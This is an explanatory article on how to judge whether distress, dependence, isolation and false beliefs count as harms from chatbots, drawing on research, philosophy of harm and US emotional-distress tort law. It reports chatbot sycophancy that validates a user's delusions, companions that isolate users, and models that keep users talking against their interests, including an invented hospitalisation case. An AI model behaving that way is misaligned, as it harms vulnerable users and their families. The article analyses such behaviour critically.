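# Thresholds for counting psychological and social harms from conversational AI

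## What does it mean to count a harm from a chatbot?

A chatbot, or conversational AI, is a computer system that holds open-ended conversations in ordinary language. Some chatbots are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Others are companion apps, such as Replika, which their makers market as friends or romantic partners. In practice, their uses overlap. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, cites British research in which only 5% of the people who turned to AI for emotional support used a companion app. Users, families, doctors and lawyers have blamed both kinds of chatbot for problems ranging from loneliness and false beliefs to psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) and suicide. Whether such a case counts as a harm from a chatbot depends on how bad the effect was and how good the evidence is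 that the chatbot caused it, and the people who count these cases have not agreed on a threshold for either.

The question arose partly because of scale. ChatGPT alone has about 900 million weekly users, and some people confide in a chatbot night after night for months. Meanwhile, newspapers reported a small number of very grave cases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a pattern in which people, often teenagers, died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot, often over thousands of messages, and lawsuits allege that inadequate safeguards contributed. The allegations alone don't establish that they did. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will fall ill or die in any given week even if chatbots do no harm, so a grave case isn't enough by itself to conclude that the chatbot was to blame. But with so many users, even a rare injury could affect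 many people. If one weekly ChatGPT user in a million were injured, that would be 900 people.

### Three kinds of harm

Psychological harm is a lasting or serious worsening of a person's mental state or functioning. For example, a man with mild worries about his heart might start asking a chatbot about every twinge and, after two months of nightly questions, be too anxious to go to work. One bad evening after an upsetting reply would not qualify.

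Relational harm is damage to a person's relationships with other people, or to the ability to form them. For example, a student who used to ring her brother after a bad day now tells the chatbot instead, and a year later she and her brother barely talk. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) describes such harms as self-concealing, meaning that the student may not notice anything has gone wrong. The paper adds that the people around the user suffer real harm too. In this example, the brother has lost closeness with his sister without ever using the chatbot.

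Epistemic harm is damage to a person's beliefs, or to the ability to form and correct them. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether he may stop paying rent, gets an enthusiastic but mistaken yes, and then dismisses everyone who tells him otherwise. Dismissing the people who could correct him probably does more damage than the mistake about the lease. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for something close to this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used the term "reality distortion potential" for a conversation's potential to lead the user to form distorted beliefs about reality. They mostly measured this potential rather than actual harm, since a transcript often doesn't show what the user went on to do.

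Other researchers categorize these harms differently. JCOTS groups them all under "emotional and relational harms". *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a taxonomy of risks in AI companionship, lists damage to a user's self-image as a relational harm, and *Affective AI Safety* does the same with grief over a chatbot that a company has changed or shut down. By the definitions above, both would be psychological harms if they were serious enough. Two counts of "relational harm" could therefore have few cases in common.

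### An invented case

The following case is invented.

A 34-year-old woman has had one depressive episode. For ten weeks, she talks to a chatbot for three hours a night. It repeatedly affirms that she has made a physics discovery that her family wants to suppress. She sleeps little, cuts ties with her sister, and spends nine days in hospital with delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. She stops using the chatbot and starts medication on the same day, then recovers.

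The woman's case is plausible, because every element of it appears in real reports. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that people had sent to a support group, the Human Line Project, about harm to their own mental health or that of someone close to them. The median age was 35. A third of the accounts described a relationship breakdown, about one in six mentioned lost sleep, and hospital admission was common. Clinicians who read the accounts found clear descriptions of delusions in 102. In 16 of those, the delusion was about a scientific or pseudoscientific discovery, and in 50, by the writer's account, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The senders chose to come forward and nobody verified what they wrote, so Morrin and colleagues treat the accounts as an early signal and draw no conclusion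 about cause.

She appears to have suffered all three kinds of harm. The break with her sister is relational. Her conviction about the discovery is epistemic, and it was also psychological once it became a delusion and put her in hospital.

### Three questions inside one threshold

If somebody says that her case "isn't really a chatbot harm", they could mean that what happened to her was not serious enough, that she would have fallen ill anyway, or that nobody has proved the connection. Any threshold for counting harms therefore has to address whether the effect is bad enough, whether the chatbot caused it, and how sure we must be. The answer to one question does not settle the others. Nine days in hospital is bad enough by almost anyone's standard, even when the cause is unknown. If a chatbot gives a tourist the wrong opening hours for a museum, the cause is clear but the effect is trivial.

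General causation is whether chatbot use can cause a given injury in people at all, and specific causation is whether it caused a particular person's injury. The terms are standard in lawsuits over toxic substances, where, as Sanders, Faigman and colleagues explain in *Differential Etiology*, the injured person must prove both. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, illustrate the difference with smoking. In the 1950s Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of nonsmokers, which helped to establish that smoking causes lung cancer. But some nonsmokers die of it too, so no one could tell from that figure alone whether a particular smoker's cancer came from cigarettes. The physics case could fail at either step. Long, flattering conversations may never bring on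 delusions in anyone, or they may do so in some people but not have done so in her.

For a single person, the usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot. If it would not have, lawyers call the chatbot a "but-for" cause, and *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes but-for causation as a fundamental requirement for liability. Applying the test to the woman means imagining the same ten weeks without the chatbot. She would still have had her history of depression, and perhaps the same sleepless nights with a notebook. The answer may differ between effects, since she might have fallen ill anyway but not quarrelled with her sister. It also depends on what replaces the chatbot. She might have stayed well with no chatbot but still fallen ill with one that politely told her the physics was wrong.

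*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that chatbots probably don't create psychosis out of nothing, because with so many users there should then have been far more clinical cases. It considers it more likely that chatbots aggravate existing problems, and that people with such problems seek out more intense conversations. The point about seeking out intense conversations is a good one, because it means that heavy use could be a symptom. The other arguments are less conclusive than they seem, because an effect confined to a small vulnerable group might barely show in clinical rates, and aggravation passes the but-for test whenever the person would otherwise have stayed well.

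### Sycophancy and alignment failure

The behaviour under suspicion in the physics case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when this is not warranted. It is easy to confuse with kindness. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test with three conditions, all of which a reply must meet:

1. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves.
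2. The reply shifts towards that cue.
3. The shift makes the reply less sound, for example because it drops a correction or leaves a doubtful premise unexamined.

If the woman writes that she is exhausted and nobody believes her, and the chatbot replies that this sounds lonely, the reply is sympathy and fails the third condition. If the chatbot replies that her equations are correct and her family is afraid of them, without checking the equations or knowing anything about the family, the reply meets all three conditions. The same praise would have been ordinary agreement if the physics had been right and the chatbot had worked through it.

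Sycophancy is one form of alignment failure, which is model behaviour that departs from what its developer intended or what its users' interests require. These two standards can conflict. A developer might want a chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot might do so with a woman who needs to sleep. Even if she approved of the conversation, it might not have served her interests. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. *LCAM* (2026), a framework for diagnosing alignment failures, warns that a conversation can feel empathic and trustworthy while it encourages over-reliance and false intimacy.

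An alignment failure in a model and a harm to a person can each occur without the other. Thousands of users might receive the same flattery about their physics and be unharmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) catalogued behaviours in the conversations of people who reported psychological harm from chatbots (an LLM, or large language model, is the technology behind them). It notes that several of these behaviours also appear in conversations without delusions. Conversely, a chatbot could answer every physics question soberly and still be what kept someone awake until four in the morning.

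### How sure is sure enough?

An evidentiary threshold is how strong the evidence must be before someone counts a case or acts on it. A low threshold lets in false positives, which are cases wrongly counted as chatbot-caused harm, while a high one produces false negatives, which are real cases left out of the count.

Courts have long used graded thresholds, and three from American law are useful here. Reasonable suspicion, which is enough for the police to stop someone briefly, requires specific facts that suggest wrongdoing, but far less than proof. Preponderance of the evidence, or "more likely than not", requires a probability above one half. Clear and convincing evidence requires the claim to be highly probable, though courts have no agreed number for this.

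The middle standard is the default in American civil cases because it divides the risk of error roughly equally between the two sides, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute about overtime pay. Courts require stronger evidence when a statute or the Constitution demands it, and in rare cases when the government takes unusually coercive action against someone. The Court's examples include involuntary commitment to a psychiatric hospital. If the woman sued the chatbot's developer, she would ordinarily have to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused her illness. If a state wanted to commit her against her will, it would need clear and convincing evidence, because wrongly confining someone is worse than wrongly making a developer pay damages.

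### Who is asking?

A doctor on her ward would ask what she has and what will keep her well. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), which considers whether "AI psychosis" should be a distinct clinical entity, applies the label to psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen "in association with" intensive or prolonged chatbot use. That wording leaves open whether the chatbot caused the symptoms, and the doctor can decide much of her treatment without knowing. An earlier depression followed by little sleep and grand ideas might suggest bipolar disorder, which would affect the choice of medication. The doctor can also advise her to stay off the chatbot, since doing so would be little burden even if the chatbot played no part.

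A court would ask whether a company owes her compensation. Julia Smakman of the Ada Lovelace Institute, writing for the policy institute CEPA, describes a hypothetical user, "Alex", whose mental health declines over months of confiding in a chatbot. He must prove that he suffered harm, that the company should have taken additional precautions, and that its failure to take them caused the harm. The woman would therefore have to show that she would have fared better with a more careful chatbot. Her doctor's comparison with no chatbot would not be enough. Under European Union product liability law, she would also need a medically recognised psychological illness. Her delusions would probably qualify, but the loss of her sister on its own would not. Intuitions about cause may also affect the result. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI*, participants tended to assign more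 causality and blame to a human than to an AI, even when both had done the same thing. Jurors with the same tendency might blame a chatbot less than they would blame a friend who had told her the same things about her family.

One woman's verdict is of limited use to a regulator, who would want to know how many people like her there are and whether a rule would prevent the next case. That requires some idea of exposure, meaning the number of people or conversations in which the harm could have occurred. The regulator may not need proof of cause. JCOTS found little scientific evidence that chatbot design causes these harms across the population, but still recommended legislation, citing the extreme harms to some users and the lack of public information about the products. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable chatbot behaviour, similarly argues for caution because companies commonly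 recall other consumer products after only a few deaths linked to their design.

The developer may never learn that she went to hospital. It has the conversation, so it would ask whether its model should have been producing those replies at all. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Microsoft, bases its method on that limitation. The team looks for behavioural risk factors, which are observable kinds of chatbot response with a plausible path to harm. They add up the detections over time because one affectionate or flattering reply may be benign when a long run of them is not. Their detectors cover eight behaviours, including claims to be conscious, encouragement to replace human relationships, and promises to agree with the user whatever the evidence. They don't present the list as exhaustive, and it doesn't include plain repeated praise for a mistaken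 discovery. Unless the chatbot also did one of the eight things, nothing in the woman's seventy nights would meet the detectors' criteria.

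## When do distress, dependence and false beliefs amount to harm?

The physics case was clearly severe, since it involved nine days in hospital. Most complaints about chatbots describe milder problems, such as a user feeling worse, being unable to stop, seeing less of her friends or believing something untrue. Deciding which of these count as harms requires some idea of what a harm is. On one account, a person is harmed if their life is worse than it would otherwise have been. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg asked instead whether somebody had wrongfully set back one of the person's interests.

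### Worse off than otherwise

Philosophers call the first of these the counterfactual comparative account. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) defines an event as harming a person overall if the person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur than they are as a result of it. The closest possible world is the one most like ours apart from the missing event.

Suppose a man of sixty moves to a new town after a divorce. He tries the chess club twice, finds it awkward, and starts spending his evenings with a companion app. He feels less lonely and never goes back to the club. The app made him better off if he would otherwise have watched television, but it probably made him worse off, and so harmed him, if he would have returned to the club and had two friends by spring. His conversations with the app could be identical in both cases.

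The answer also depends on what makes a life go well. If only feelings matter, an enjoyable evening with an app may be as good as one with a friend, but not if friendship is valuable in itself. De Villiers-Botha (2018) argues in *Harm* that the account is not neutral between such theories, although its defenders often say it is. The chess player's case supports this argument.

The account has trouble with backup causes. If, without the app, the woman with the physics discovery would have used an equally flattering rival, she would have been no better off, so the account implies that the app did not harm her overall. Perry's *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003) discusses a real case with a similar structure, in which two fires joined and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire left the owner worse off than he would have been without it, yet he lost his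 house. Hanna thinks the account can survive such cases if we distinguish overall harm from harm in a particular respect.

Adam Wingårdh goes further in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), arguing that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would otherwise have been better off. If Wingårdh is right, there may be no fact about whether the chess player would have gone a third time, and better records of his evenings would not settle the question.

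Hanna does offer one useful fix, which is to require that the event make things worse by at least a certain amount. This would exclude one upsetting evening. He also discusses failures to help, using an example in which Batman means to give Robin some golf clubs until the Joker talks him out of it. Hanna concludes that the Joker harmed Robin, though only a little. A chatbot that talks someone out of seeing a doctor is in the Joker's position, while one that never mentions doctors may only have failed to help.

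### Setbacks to interests

Feinberg's *Harm and Self-Interest* starts from a person's interests, the things they have a stake in, and divides them into two kinds. Welfare interests are in things we need whatever our goals, such as health and enough money, and we have them even if we don't want those things. Ulterior interests are in long-range goals, such as raising a family or writing a book, and we have them only because we want those goals steadily and deeply. A passing desire creates no interest, and Feinberg says that people are often disappointed or frustrated without being harmed. A woman who is upset because an update changed her AI companion's manner has not yet been harmed in Feinberg's sense. If she can't sleep for a month, she has been harmed, because her health is at stake.

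*Taming the Beast*, Henberg's review of Feinberg's book *Harm to Others*, gives two of Feinberg's reasons for not using suffering as the measure of harm. Unusually sensitive people may suffer from things that others are entitled to do, and some harms cause no suffering, as when someone's reputation is damaged without their knowledge. The second reason matters for relational harm, which the user may not notice.

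For the purposes of criminal law, Feinberg counted a setback as harm only if it was also a wrong, meaning an indefensible violation of someone's rights. If the chess player would have made friends without the app, then on the counterfactual account it harmed him, whatever its developer did. On Feinberg's account, it matters whether the app merely kept him company or the developer had designed it to plead with him not to go out. If it merely kept him company, probably nobody wronged him, although he lost the same friends. Feinberg also held that only human beings, including organisations of them, can "invade" an interest, so an earthquake can't, however much damage it does. The wrong would therefore have to lie in what the developer did or failed to do, rather than in the chatbot's replies as such.

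The accounts also overlap, since Feinberg's full definition, which Perry quotes, includes a counterfactual test. Feinberg thought that a person's interests could be added up into one, so he concluded that a rescuer who has to break a man's arm to save his life has not harmed him. Perry disagrees because he thinks health, dignity, privacy and other interests have no common measure. In his view, the broken arm is a harm that the rescue may justify. By the same reasoning, the chess player's comfort might justify the loss of his prospective friends, but the loss would still be a harm.

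Perry also drops the requirement of fault. He argues that someone who sets back another person's interest has harmed them, and that fault bears on blame and liability. This rule is better for counting cases because a doctor can find out that a patient has stopped sleeping but not whether a company was negligent. Counting only cases that involve a wrong would also leave out people injured by a blameless design. Courts can decide separately whether there was a wrong, and tort law has its own severity rules.

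### Which baseline for relationships?

One can compare a person's life with how it was before, rather than with how it would otherwise have gone. Perry prefers this historical baseline for deciding whether a harm has occurred, and uses the counterfactual one to decide how much compensation is due. This division works well for adults' relationships. The student who now barely talks to her brother has lost something that both of them could describe, and whether they would have drifted apart anyway is a question about what caused the loss.

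Comparing a person's state before and after they use an app is a poor way to identify harm in young people. A thirteen-year-old who has never had a close friend might, with a companion app to talk to, never learn how to make one. She would be no worse off than before, but she would have missed something she would otherwise have gained. Only a comparison with how she would have developed without the app can reveal that loss. Feinberg made the same point with a contestant who would have won a beauty pageant but misses it because somebody detains her. She is no worse off than before, but he thought it obvious that she had been harmed. Judging relational harm in children therefore requires a counterfactual baseline, which in practice means comparing them with similar children who don't use the app.

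Counting contacts is a poor measure with either baseline. A woman who leaves a cruel husband after talking it over with a chatbot has one relationship fewer and may be much better off. The measure should reflect what the relationships provided, such as someone who would notice if she were ill or tell her she was wrong. Courts already make judgments of this kind about families. Huntington's *AI Companions and Family Law* proposes family law as a model for regulating AI companions because it supports good relationships and intervenes in abusive or neglectful ones. She describes companions that criticise their users relentlessly and try to isolate them from other people.

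### False beliefs and lost judgement

A chatbot tells a man that the Great Fire of London began in a candle shop, when in fact it began in a bakery. He believes it but never mentions it to anyone, and the mistake has no practical consequences for him. On Feinberg's account, the error does not harm him unless he has a stake in the truth, as he would if he were writing a book about the fire. Nor does it harm him on the counterfactual account, unless knowing the truth makes a life better in itself. This seems right, because if every factual error counted as an epistemic harm, most of the harms counted would be trivial.

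Some false beliefs are dangerous but have not yet done any damage. A man may wrongly believe that two medicines are safe to combine, yet never combine them. Perry argues that exposing someone to a risk is not in itself a harm, so this belief should be counted as a risk.

A false belief is harder to judge when it feels good and concerns something central to a person's life. The woman with the physics discovery might never fall ill or quarrel with anyone. She might spend twenty contented years on her theory and die believing in it. If well-being consists of feelings, she did well. But she presumably wanted to discover something, not just to feel that she had. On Feinberg's account, the chatbot's praise set back that interest if honest criticism would have led her to work on something more likely to be true. Her case resembles that of the person who never hears that their reputation has been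 ruined.

A false belief often does less damage than the refusal to be corrected, as with the tenant who dismissed everyone who corrected him. *Speaking to No One* (Brosnahan and Lipińska, 2026) describes a continuum from harmless habits of treating a chatbot as a person, through destabilising uncertainty about what it is, to rare cases of clinical delusion. Most users on it do not meet the clinical criteria. A man who says that his chatbot companion "missed him" could be anywhere on this continuum, and his response when a friend objects is more informative than the remark itself. If he can hear the objection out and check it, his judgement is intact even if his belief is silly.

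Losing some skills matters more than losing others. Many drivers can no longer find their way without satellite navigation, and few of them feel injured. Feinberg's distinction between interests explains the difference. Navigation serves particular purposes, while the ability to judge whom to trust, or when to see a doctor, serves almost any purpose a person could have. That makes it a welfare interest, and losing it is a setback even for someone who doesn't mind. To detect the loss, a researcher would have to test people without the chatbot and compare the results with their earlier performance. Few users have an earlier score, so researchers would usually have to compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots.

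### Users who endorse the relationship

Some users know that they depend on a chatbot and that their families disapprove, but say they are happy. Feinberg's essay offers an argument in their favor. He considers a man of bad character who is content with himself, and concludes that becoming a better person would not be in the man's interest, because he doesn't want it. By the same argument, a user who doesn't want human friends loses no ulterior interest by going without them, even if others find his life sad.

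A user's consent strengthens the case against legal interference, but the user may still be harmed. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* describes Feinberg's liberalism as allowing the criminal law to prevent only wrongful harm and wrongful offence to others, subject to the maxim *volenti non fit injuria* (no wrong is done to someone who consents). Perry examines Seana Shiffrin's theory, which defines harm largely in terms of conditions from which a person is reasonably alienated or which conflict with what she would rationally will. He worries that this makes harm too subjective. He thinks a harm generally remains a harm even when someone consents to it. On his view, exhaustion from talking all night could still count as a harm to a user who accepted it.

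The chatbot may also have helped to produce the user's endorsement. If a companion has spent a year agreeing that the user's friends never understood him, his report that he doesn't miss them is weak evidence. It would be stronger if he had preferred solitude before he opened the app, if he still preferred the arrangement after a month without the app, or if he could say what he had given up.

A reasonable rule is to accept the user's judgment about things whose value to him depends on wanting them, such as a large circle of friends, unless there is evidence that the chatbot shaped that judgment. His judgment should count for less on sleep, health, and the ability to form relationships later if he changes his mind. It should not count at all on other people's losses, such as those of a sister who wanted to stay close to him. This rule misses some real losses when nobody can reconstruct what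 the user used to want, but the alternative is to let outsiders decide which attachments are good for an adult.

### Overdue recognition or inflation?

Counting distress, dependence and false beliefs as harms could be seen as "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the gradual widening of psychology's concepts of harm. *The Most Dangerous Creep On Campus* (Haidt, 2016) includes long extracts from his article. Haslam distinguished vertical creep, in which a concept extends to milder cases, from horizontal creep, in which it extends to new kinds of case. Trauma is an example of vertical creep. In 1980 the American psychiatric manual required a traumatic event to be outside the range of usual human experience and distressing to almost everyone. By the time Haslam wrote, one US government agency's definition covered any event or circumstances that a person experienced as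 harmful and that had lasting adverse effects. Bullying is an example of horizontal creep, since the term once referred to children's behaviour towards one another and came to include what adults do at work and what people do online.

Terms for harm from chatbots can expand both vertically, to milder cases, and horizontally, to new kinds of cases. "AI psychosis" expands vertically when people use it for any odd belief picked up from a chatbot. "Addiction" had already expanded horizontally, from drugs to gambling and the internet, before anyone applied it to conversation with a companion chatbot. Counting a lapsed friendship or a damaged ability to weigh evidence as a harm alongside depression also expands the concept horizontally.

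Haslam called the implications of concept creep ambivalent, and wrote that each widening of "prejudice", one of his six case studies, was arguably well justified. Haidt, whose commentary accompanies the extracts, is much more hostile to creep. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) reviews evidence on both sides. People with broader concepts of mental disorder had more favourable attitudes to seeking help. But in an experiment, people led to adopt a broader concept of trauma were more likely to report lasting effects after watching a disturbing video. In an interview with Mad in America, Haslam added that loose use of a term can make people with severe injuries feel trivialised. He said it is an open question whether the benefits or the drawbacks are greater.

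In that interview, he cited sexual harassment as a case where widening a concept helped, because it exposed bad behaviour that people had tolerated. The philosopher Miranda Fricker also discusses sexual harassment in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), through the case of Carmita Wood, who quit her job at Cornell University because a professor repeatedly groped her and made sexual gestures. When Wood applied for unemployment benefit, she had to say why she had quit. She had no accepted term for what had happened, so she wrote that her reasons were personal, and she lost the claim. In 1975 she and a group of other women found that they had all had similar experiences, and they settled on the name "sexual harassment".

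Fricker calls Wood's predicament hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when people can't understand an important experience or explain it to others because their group has had too little say in shaping society's shared concepts. Fricker considers a patient with an illness that medicine hasn't yet described to be unlucky, but not a victim of this injustice. Many chatbot users are probably more like this patient than like Wood, since the technology is new to everyone. But people who fall in love with a chatbot are ridiculed, and the companies hold most of the transcripts, so some users may have less say than others about what counts as an injury. Fricker's argument shows that real injuries can lack names, but it can't establish that a newly named injury is real.

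Evidence could help distinguish overdue recognition of harm from inflation of the concept. Haslam and colleagues describe detecting concept creep by applying old and new criteria to the same people. A meta-analysis of studies that did this with successive editions of the American psychiatric manual found no general loosening between 1980 and 2013, although the criteria for some conditions, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had widened. Researchers could apply an early and a later definition of chatbot harm to the same set of cases. If the later definition included more of them, the concept would have grown, and researchers could then examine the extra cases. It would suggest overdue recognition if the people in those cases had lost as much sleep, work or contact with family as those the old definition covered, and inflation if they were doing about as well as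 similar users with no complaint.

Timing is also evidence. Wood had lost her job before anyone coined the term, so the term can't have caused her injury. Chat logs are dated, so researchers could look for the same pattern of decline in conversations from before newspapers took up "AI psychosis". They could also test the effect of a label by telling a random half of a group of heavy users that they may be dependent, then seeing whether those users seek help, become more distressed, or both.

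### Precedents and calls for a theory

Privacy law went through a similar argument. In *Privacy Harms* (2022), the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove criticised American courts for dismissing privacy claims because judges did not recognise the plaintiffs' injuries. The effects on each person were often small, such as anxiety or inconvenience, but a great many people were affected. Citron and Solove classified the injuries by the interest at stake, and their categories included psychological, autonomy and relationship harms. They also argued that some lawsuits should not require proof of harm, because the purpose of those lawsuits was not compensation.

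The precedent helps answer the objection that injuries to relationships or to a person's control over their choices are too intangible to recognise, but it helps less with slow decline. A privacy claim usually concerns an identifiable act, such as a leak or a broken promise, whereas the student who stopped ringing her brother can't identify when the harm occurred. Small effects on many people are better measured as a change in the population's average than as a count of cases. If a hundred million users became slightly lonelier, that would be important, but it would not amount to a hundred million injuries of the kind the woman in the physics case suffered.

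Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, argue that the law handles "one-shot" harms well but handles harms that build up over months poorly. They call for a theory of harm and benefit for companion AI that establishes what is harmful, for whom and in which contexts. They propose a framework of "intimacy capitalism", in which a company can change or end a close relationship at will, or charge more once the user depends on it. This framework helps identify wrongs but does not yet show which users are harmed, since many customers of an exploitative company may be unharmed and a customer of a scrupulous one may still be harmed.

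### Tests of severity

The most familiar test is diagnosis, which trained people make using published criteria, but it misses anyone who never sees a doctor and nearly all harms to relationships. An impairment test is based on whether the person can still work, study, sleep, look after themselves and keep up relationships. It covers more kinds of harm, though a person with savings and a patient employer can decline a long way before any impairment shows. Requiring problems to last a minimum time excludes a single bad evening, but any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary and doesn't account for intensity. Reversibility helps in ranking harms, but it is a poor reason to exclude them, since a broken leg is a harm even though it heals.

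The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, lists the factors to consider as severity, context and cumulative effects, scale and intensity, the vulnerability of those affected, and duration and reversibility. Including cumulative effects answers part of Teo and colleagues' complaint, but they note that the Act gives little guidance on how to assess such effects case by case.

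In a variant of the physics case, the woman is never hospitalized. She spends the same ten weeks with the chatbot, but she keeps going to work and doesn't see a doctor. In the eleventh week she stops using it, and over the next two weeks her conviction about the discovery fades. A year later the sisters are still not speaking.

Her case would not count as harm under a test that requires a recorded diagnosis. But a psychiatrist who saw her in the eighth week might have diagnosed delusional disorder, which the current American diagnostic manual allows after one month of delusions, even in people who otherwise function fairly well. The impairment test gives a mixed result for her work and sleep and a clear one for her relationships. Her lost sleep, false belief and estrangement from her sister would all count if a harm had to last at least one month, but only the estrangement would count if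 it had to last six. She has since recovered from everything except the estrangement, but nobody could have known that in the tenth week.

She should still count as a case of harm, provided the AI was a cause. Her estrangement from her sister is a relational harm, and ten weeks of lost sleep and a conviction that drove them apart are a serious worsening of her functioning, even though it passed. This judgment rests mainly on impairment, while the duration rules out a bad patch. A diagnosis would have made the case easier to record but would not have changed what she lost. If she had slept normally, stayed close to her sister and spent ten cheerful weeks on a mistaken physics theory before dropping it, she would not have met any of the four tests for harm.

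## How does tort law decide which emotional injuries to compensate?

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets people sue for compensation when someone has wrongfully injured them. It has long covered distress that comes with a physical injury. If a careless driver breaks a cyclist's leg, she can claim for her fear and sleepless nights as well as her hospital bill. Distress alone is much harder to claim for, and it is the only injury that most people who blame a chatbot have suffered. (When a user dies, as in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the family can sue over the death itself.) Around 1900, American courts generally refused claims for distress alone. They have since allowed some under a succession of rules about who may sue, several of which have little to do with how badly the person was hurt.

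### Why courts distrusted these claims

Judges worried that people would fake distress. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals' *Hedgepeth v. Whitman Walker Clinic* (2011) recounts an 1896 case in which the court refused damages for injured nerves because such injuries are easy to fake and hard to disprove. The Supreme Court of California's *Dillon v. Legg* (1968) traces defendants' use of this argument to a 1348 case in which a tavern-keeper's wife dodged a hatchet thrown by an angry customer.

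Judges also feared a flood of honest claims, because one careless act can frighten or grieve many people. Lawyers call this the floodgates argument. The U.S. Supreme Court said in a 1994 railway case, quoted by the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, that this concern has nothing to do with fraud, because these people really have suffered. Rabin (2009) describes the same caution in early twentieth-century cases about product and workplace accidents, where courts feared that liability would crush defendants.

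A related objection is that liability could be out of proportion to fault. A driver who looks away for a second has been careless, but few people would make her pay everyone who mourns the pedestrian she hit. Her insurer would pass the cost on to other drivers, as the Supreme Court of California noted in *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989). A Washington court went further in 1939 and defended "the privilege of being careless whether we inflict mental distress on our neighbors". Ordinary life would be hard without some such privilege. Amendola (2019) quotes a milder version from the Second Restatement, which says that some passing distress is simply part of life. (The Restatements are summaries of American common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. They bind nobody until a court adopts them.)

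Better evidence helps courts identify fraudulent claims, but it doesn't limit the number of genuine ones. For example, the woman in the physics case could produce seventy nights of transcripts, so nobody would have to take her word for what the chatbot told her, but millions of other users could produce transcripts too.

### Impact, symptoms and danger

Under the physical impact rule, people could claim for distress only if something had struck or touched them. Even trivial contact could be enough, such as medical gauze left inside a patient in one District of Columbia case. The rule was a poor test of whether claimants were honest, since a car that misses someone by an inch may frighten them as much as one that hits them.

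Many courts required physical symptoms instead. Under the Second Restatement, passing dizziness or vomiting did not qualify, but months of headaches might amount to physical illness, and courts might classify a long mental disturbance as illness too. The woman's ten weeks of lost sleep and her time in hospital might therefore have qualified. A man whose personality changed but who ate and slept normally would have had more trouble qualifying, even if he had lost a great deal.

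The zone-of-danger rule removed the requirement of physical contact. Instead, the defendant's carelessness had to put the claimant in danger of physical injury, and the claimant had to fear for their own safety. The results could be strange. Courts in the District of Columbia allowed a claim by a diner who might have swallowed a worm, but rejected one by a person who saw several relatives die in a crash at a bus stop. Most chatbot users would fail this test. The physics conversations disrupted the woman's life, but they never put her in immediate danger of bodily injury.

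### Bystanders

The Supreme Court of California revised its rules on compensation for emotional distress four times between 1968 and 1992, and its judgments contain most of the arguments for and against allowing it.

The earliest of the four began when a car struck and killed a small girl, Erin Dillon, as she crossed a road in Sacramento County in 1964. Her mother and sister both saw it. The trial judge dismissed the mother's claim because she had been outside the zone of danger, but let the sister's go ahead because she might have been inside it, though the two had been a few yards apart. In *Dillon* the Supreme Court of California called the zone-of-danger rule hopelessly artificial and allowed the mother to sue.

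The majority answered the old fears of dishonest claims and too many claims. They wrote that courts separate honest claims from dishonest ones every day, and that the chance of a few liars winning doesn't justify turning away everyone else. They limited the number of claims by making a careless person liable only for distress that person could reasonably have foreseen. Judges would consider whether the claimant was near the accident, saw it happen rather than hearing about it later, and was closely related to the victim.

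Justice Burke, dissenting, predicted that these guidelines would lead to arbitrary distinctions. He asked whether they would cover distress over an injury to a beloved niece or a lifelong friend, or the distress of a mother who learns of the accident only when someone carries her injured child into the house. Later cases supported his prediction. One court allowed a claim by a mother who reached her child moments after the injury. Another rejected a claim by parents who reached their electrocuted child in under a minute, because the current was no longer passing through him.

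Maria Thing's case reached the court in 1989. A car had hit her son, and she heard about it from her daughter, ran to the road and found him bloody and unconscious. She thought he was dead. The court ruled against her, and in *Thing* it turned the flexible guidelines into fixed requirements. A bystander must:

1. be closely related to the victim;
2. be present when the injury happens and know that it is happening;
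3. suffer serious distress, beyond what an unconnected witness would feel and not abnormal in the circumstances.

The majority reasoned that foreseeability sets almost no limit on claims for distress, since anyone can foresee that a child's injury will devastate the people who love him. They wanted a clear line that insurers and trial judges could apply, and admitted the line was arbitrary. Justice Kaufman agreed that Thing should lose but complained that his colleagues had acknowledged the arbitrariness "almost cheerfully". He questioned whether courts should compensate people for distress at someone else's injury at all.

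These requirements would exclude nearly all relatives of chatbot users. Courts developed them for car crashes, where the injury takes a second and a witness can see it. A user's decline takes weeks and happens in private, and the family often discovers the conversations afterwards. The sister in the physics case did not witness an accident, and even if she had sat beside the screen, she might have thought the conversations were a hobby.

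### Direct victims

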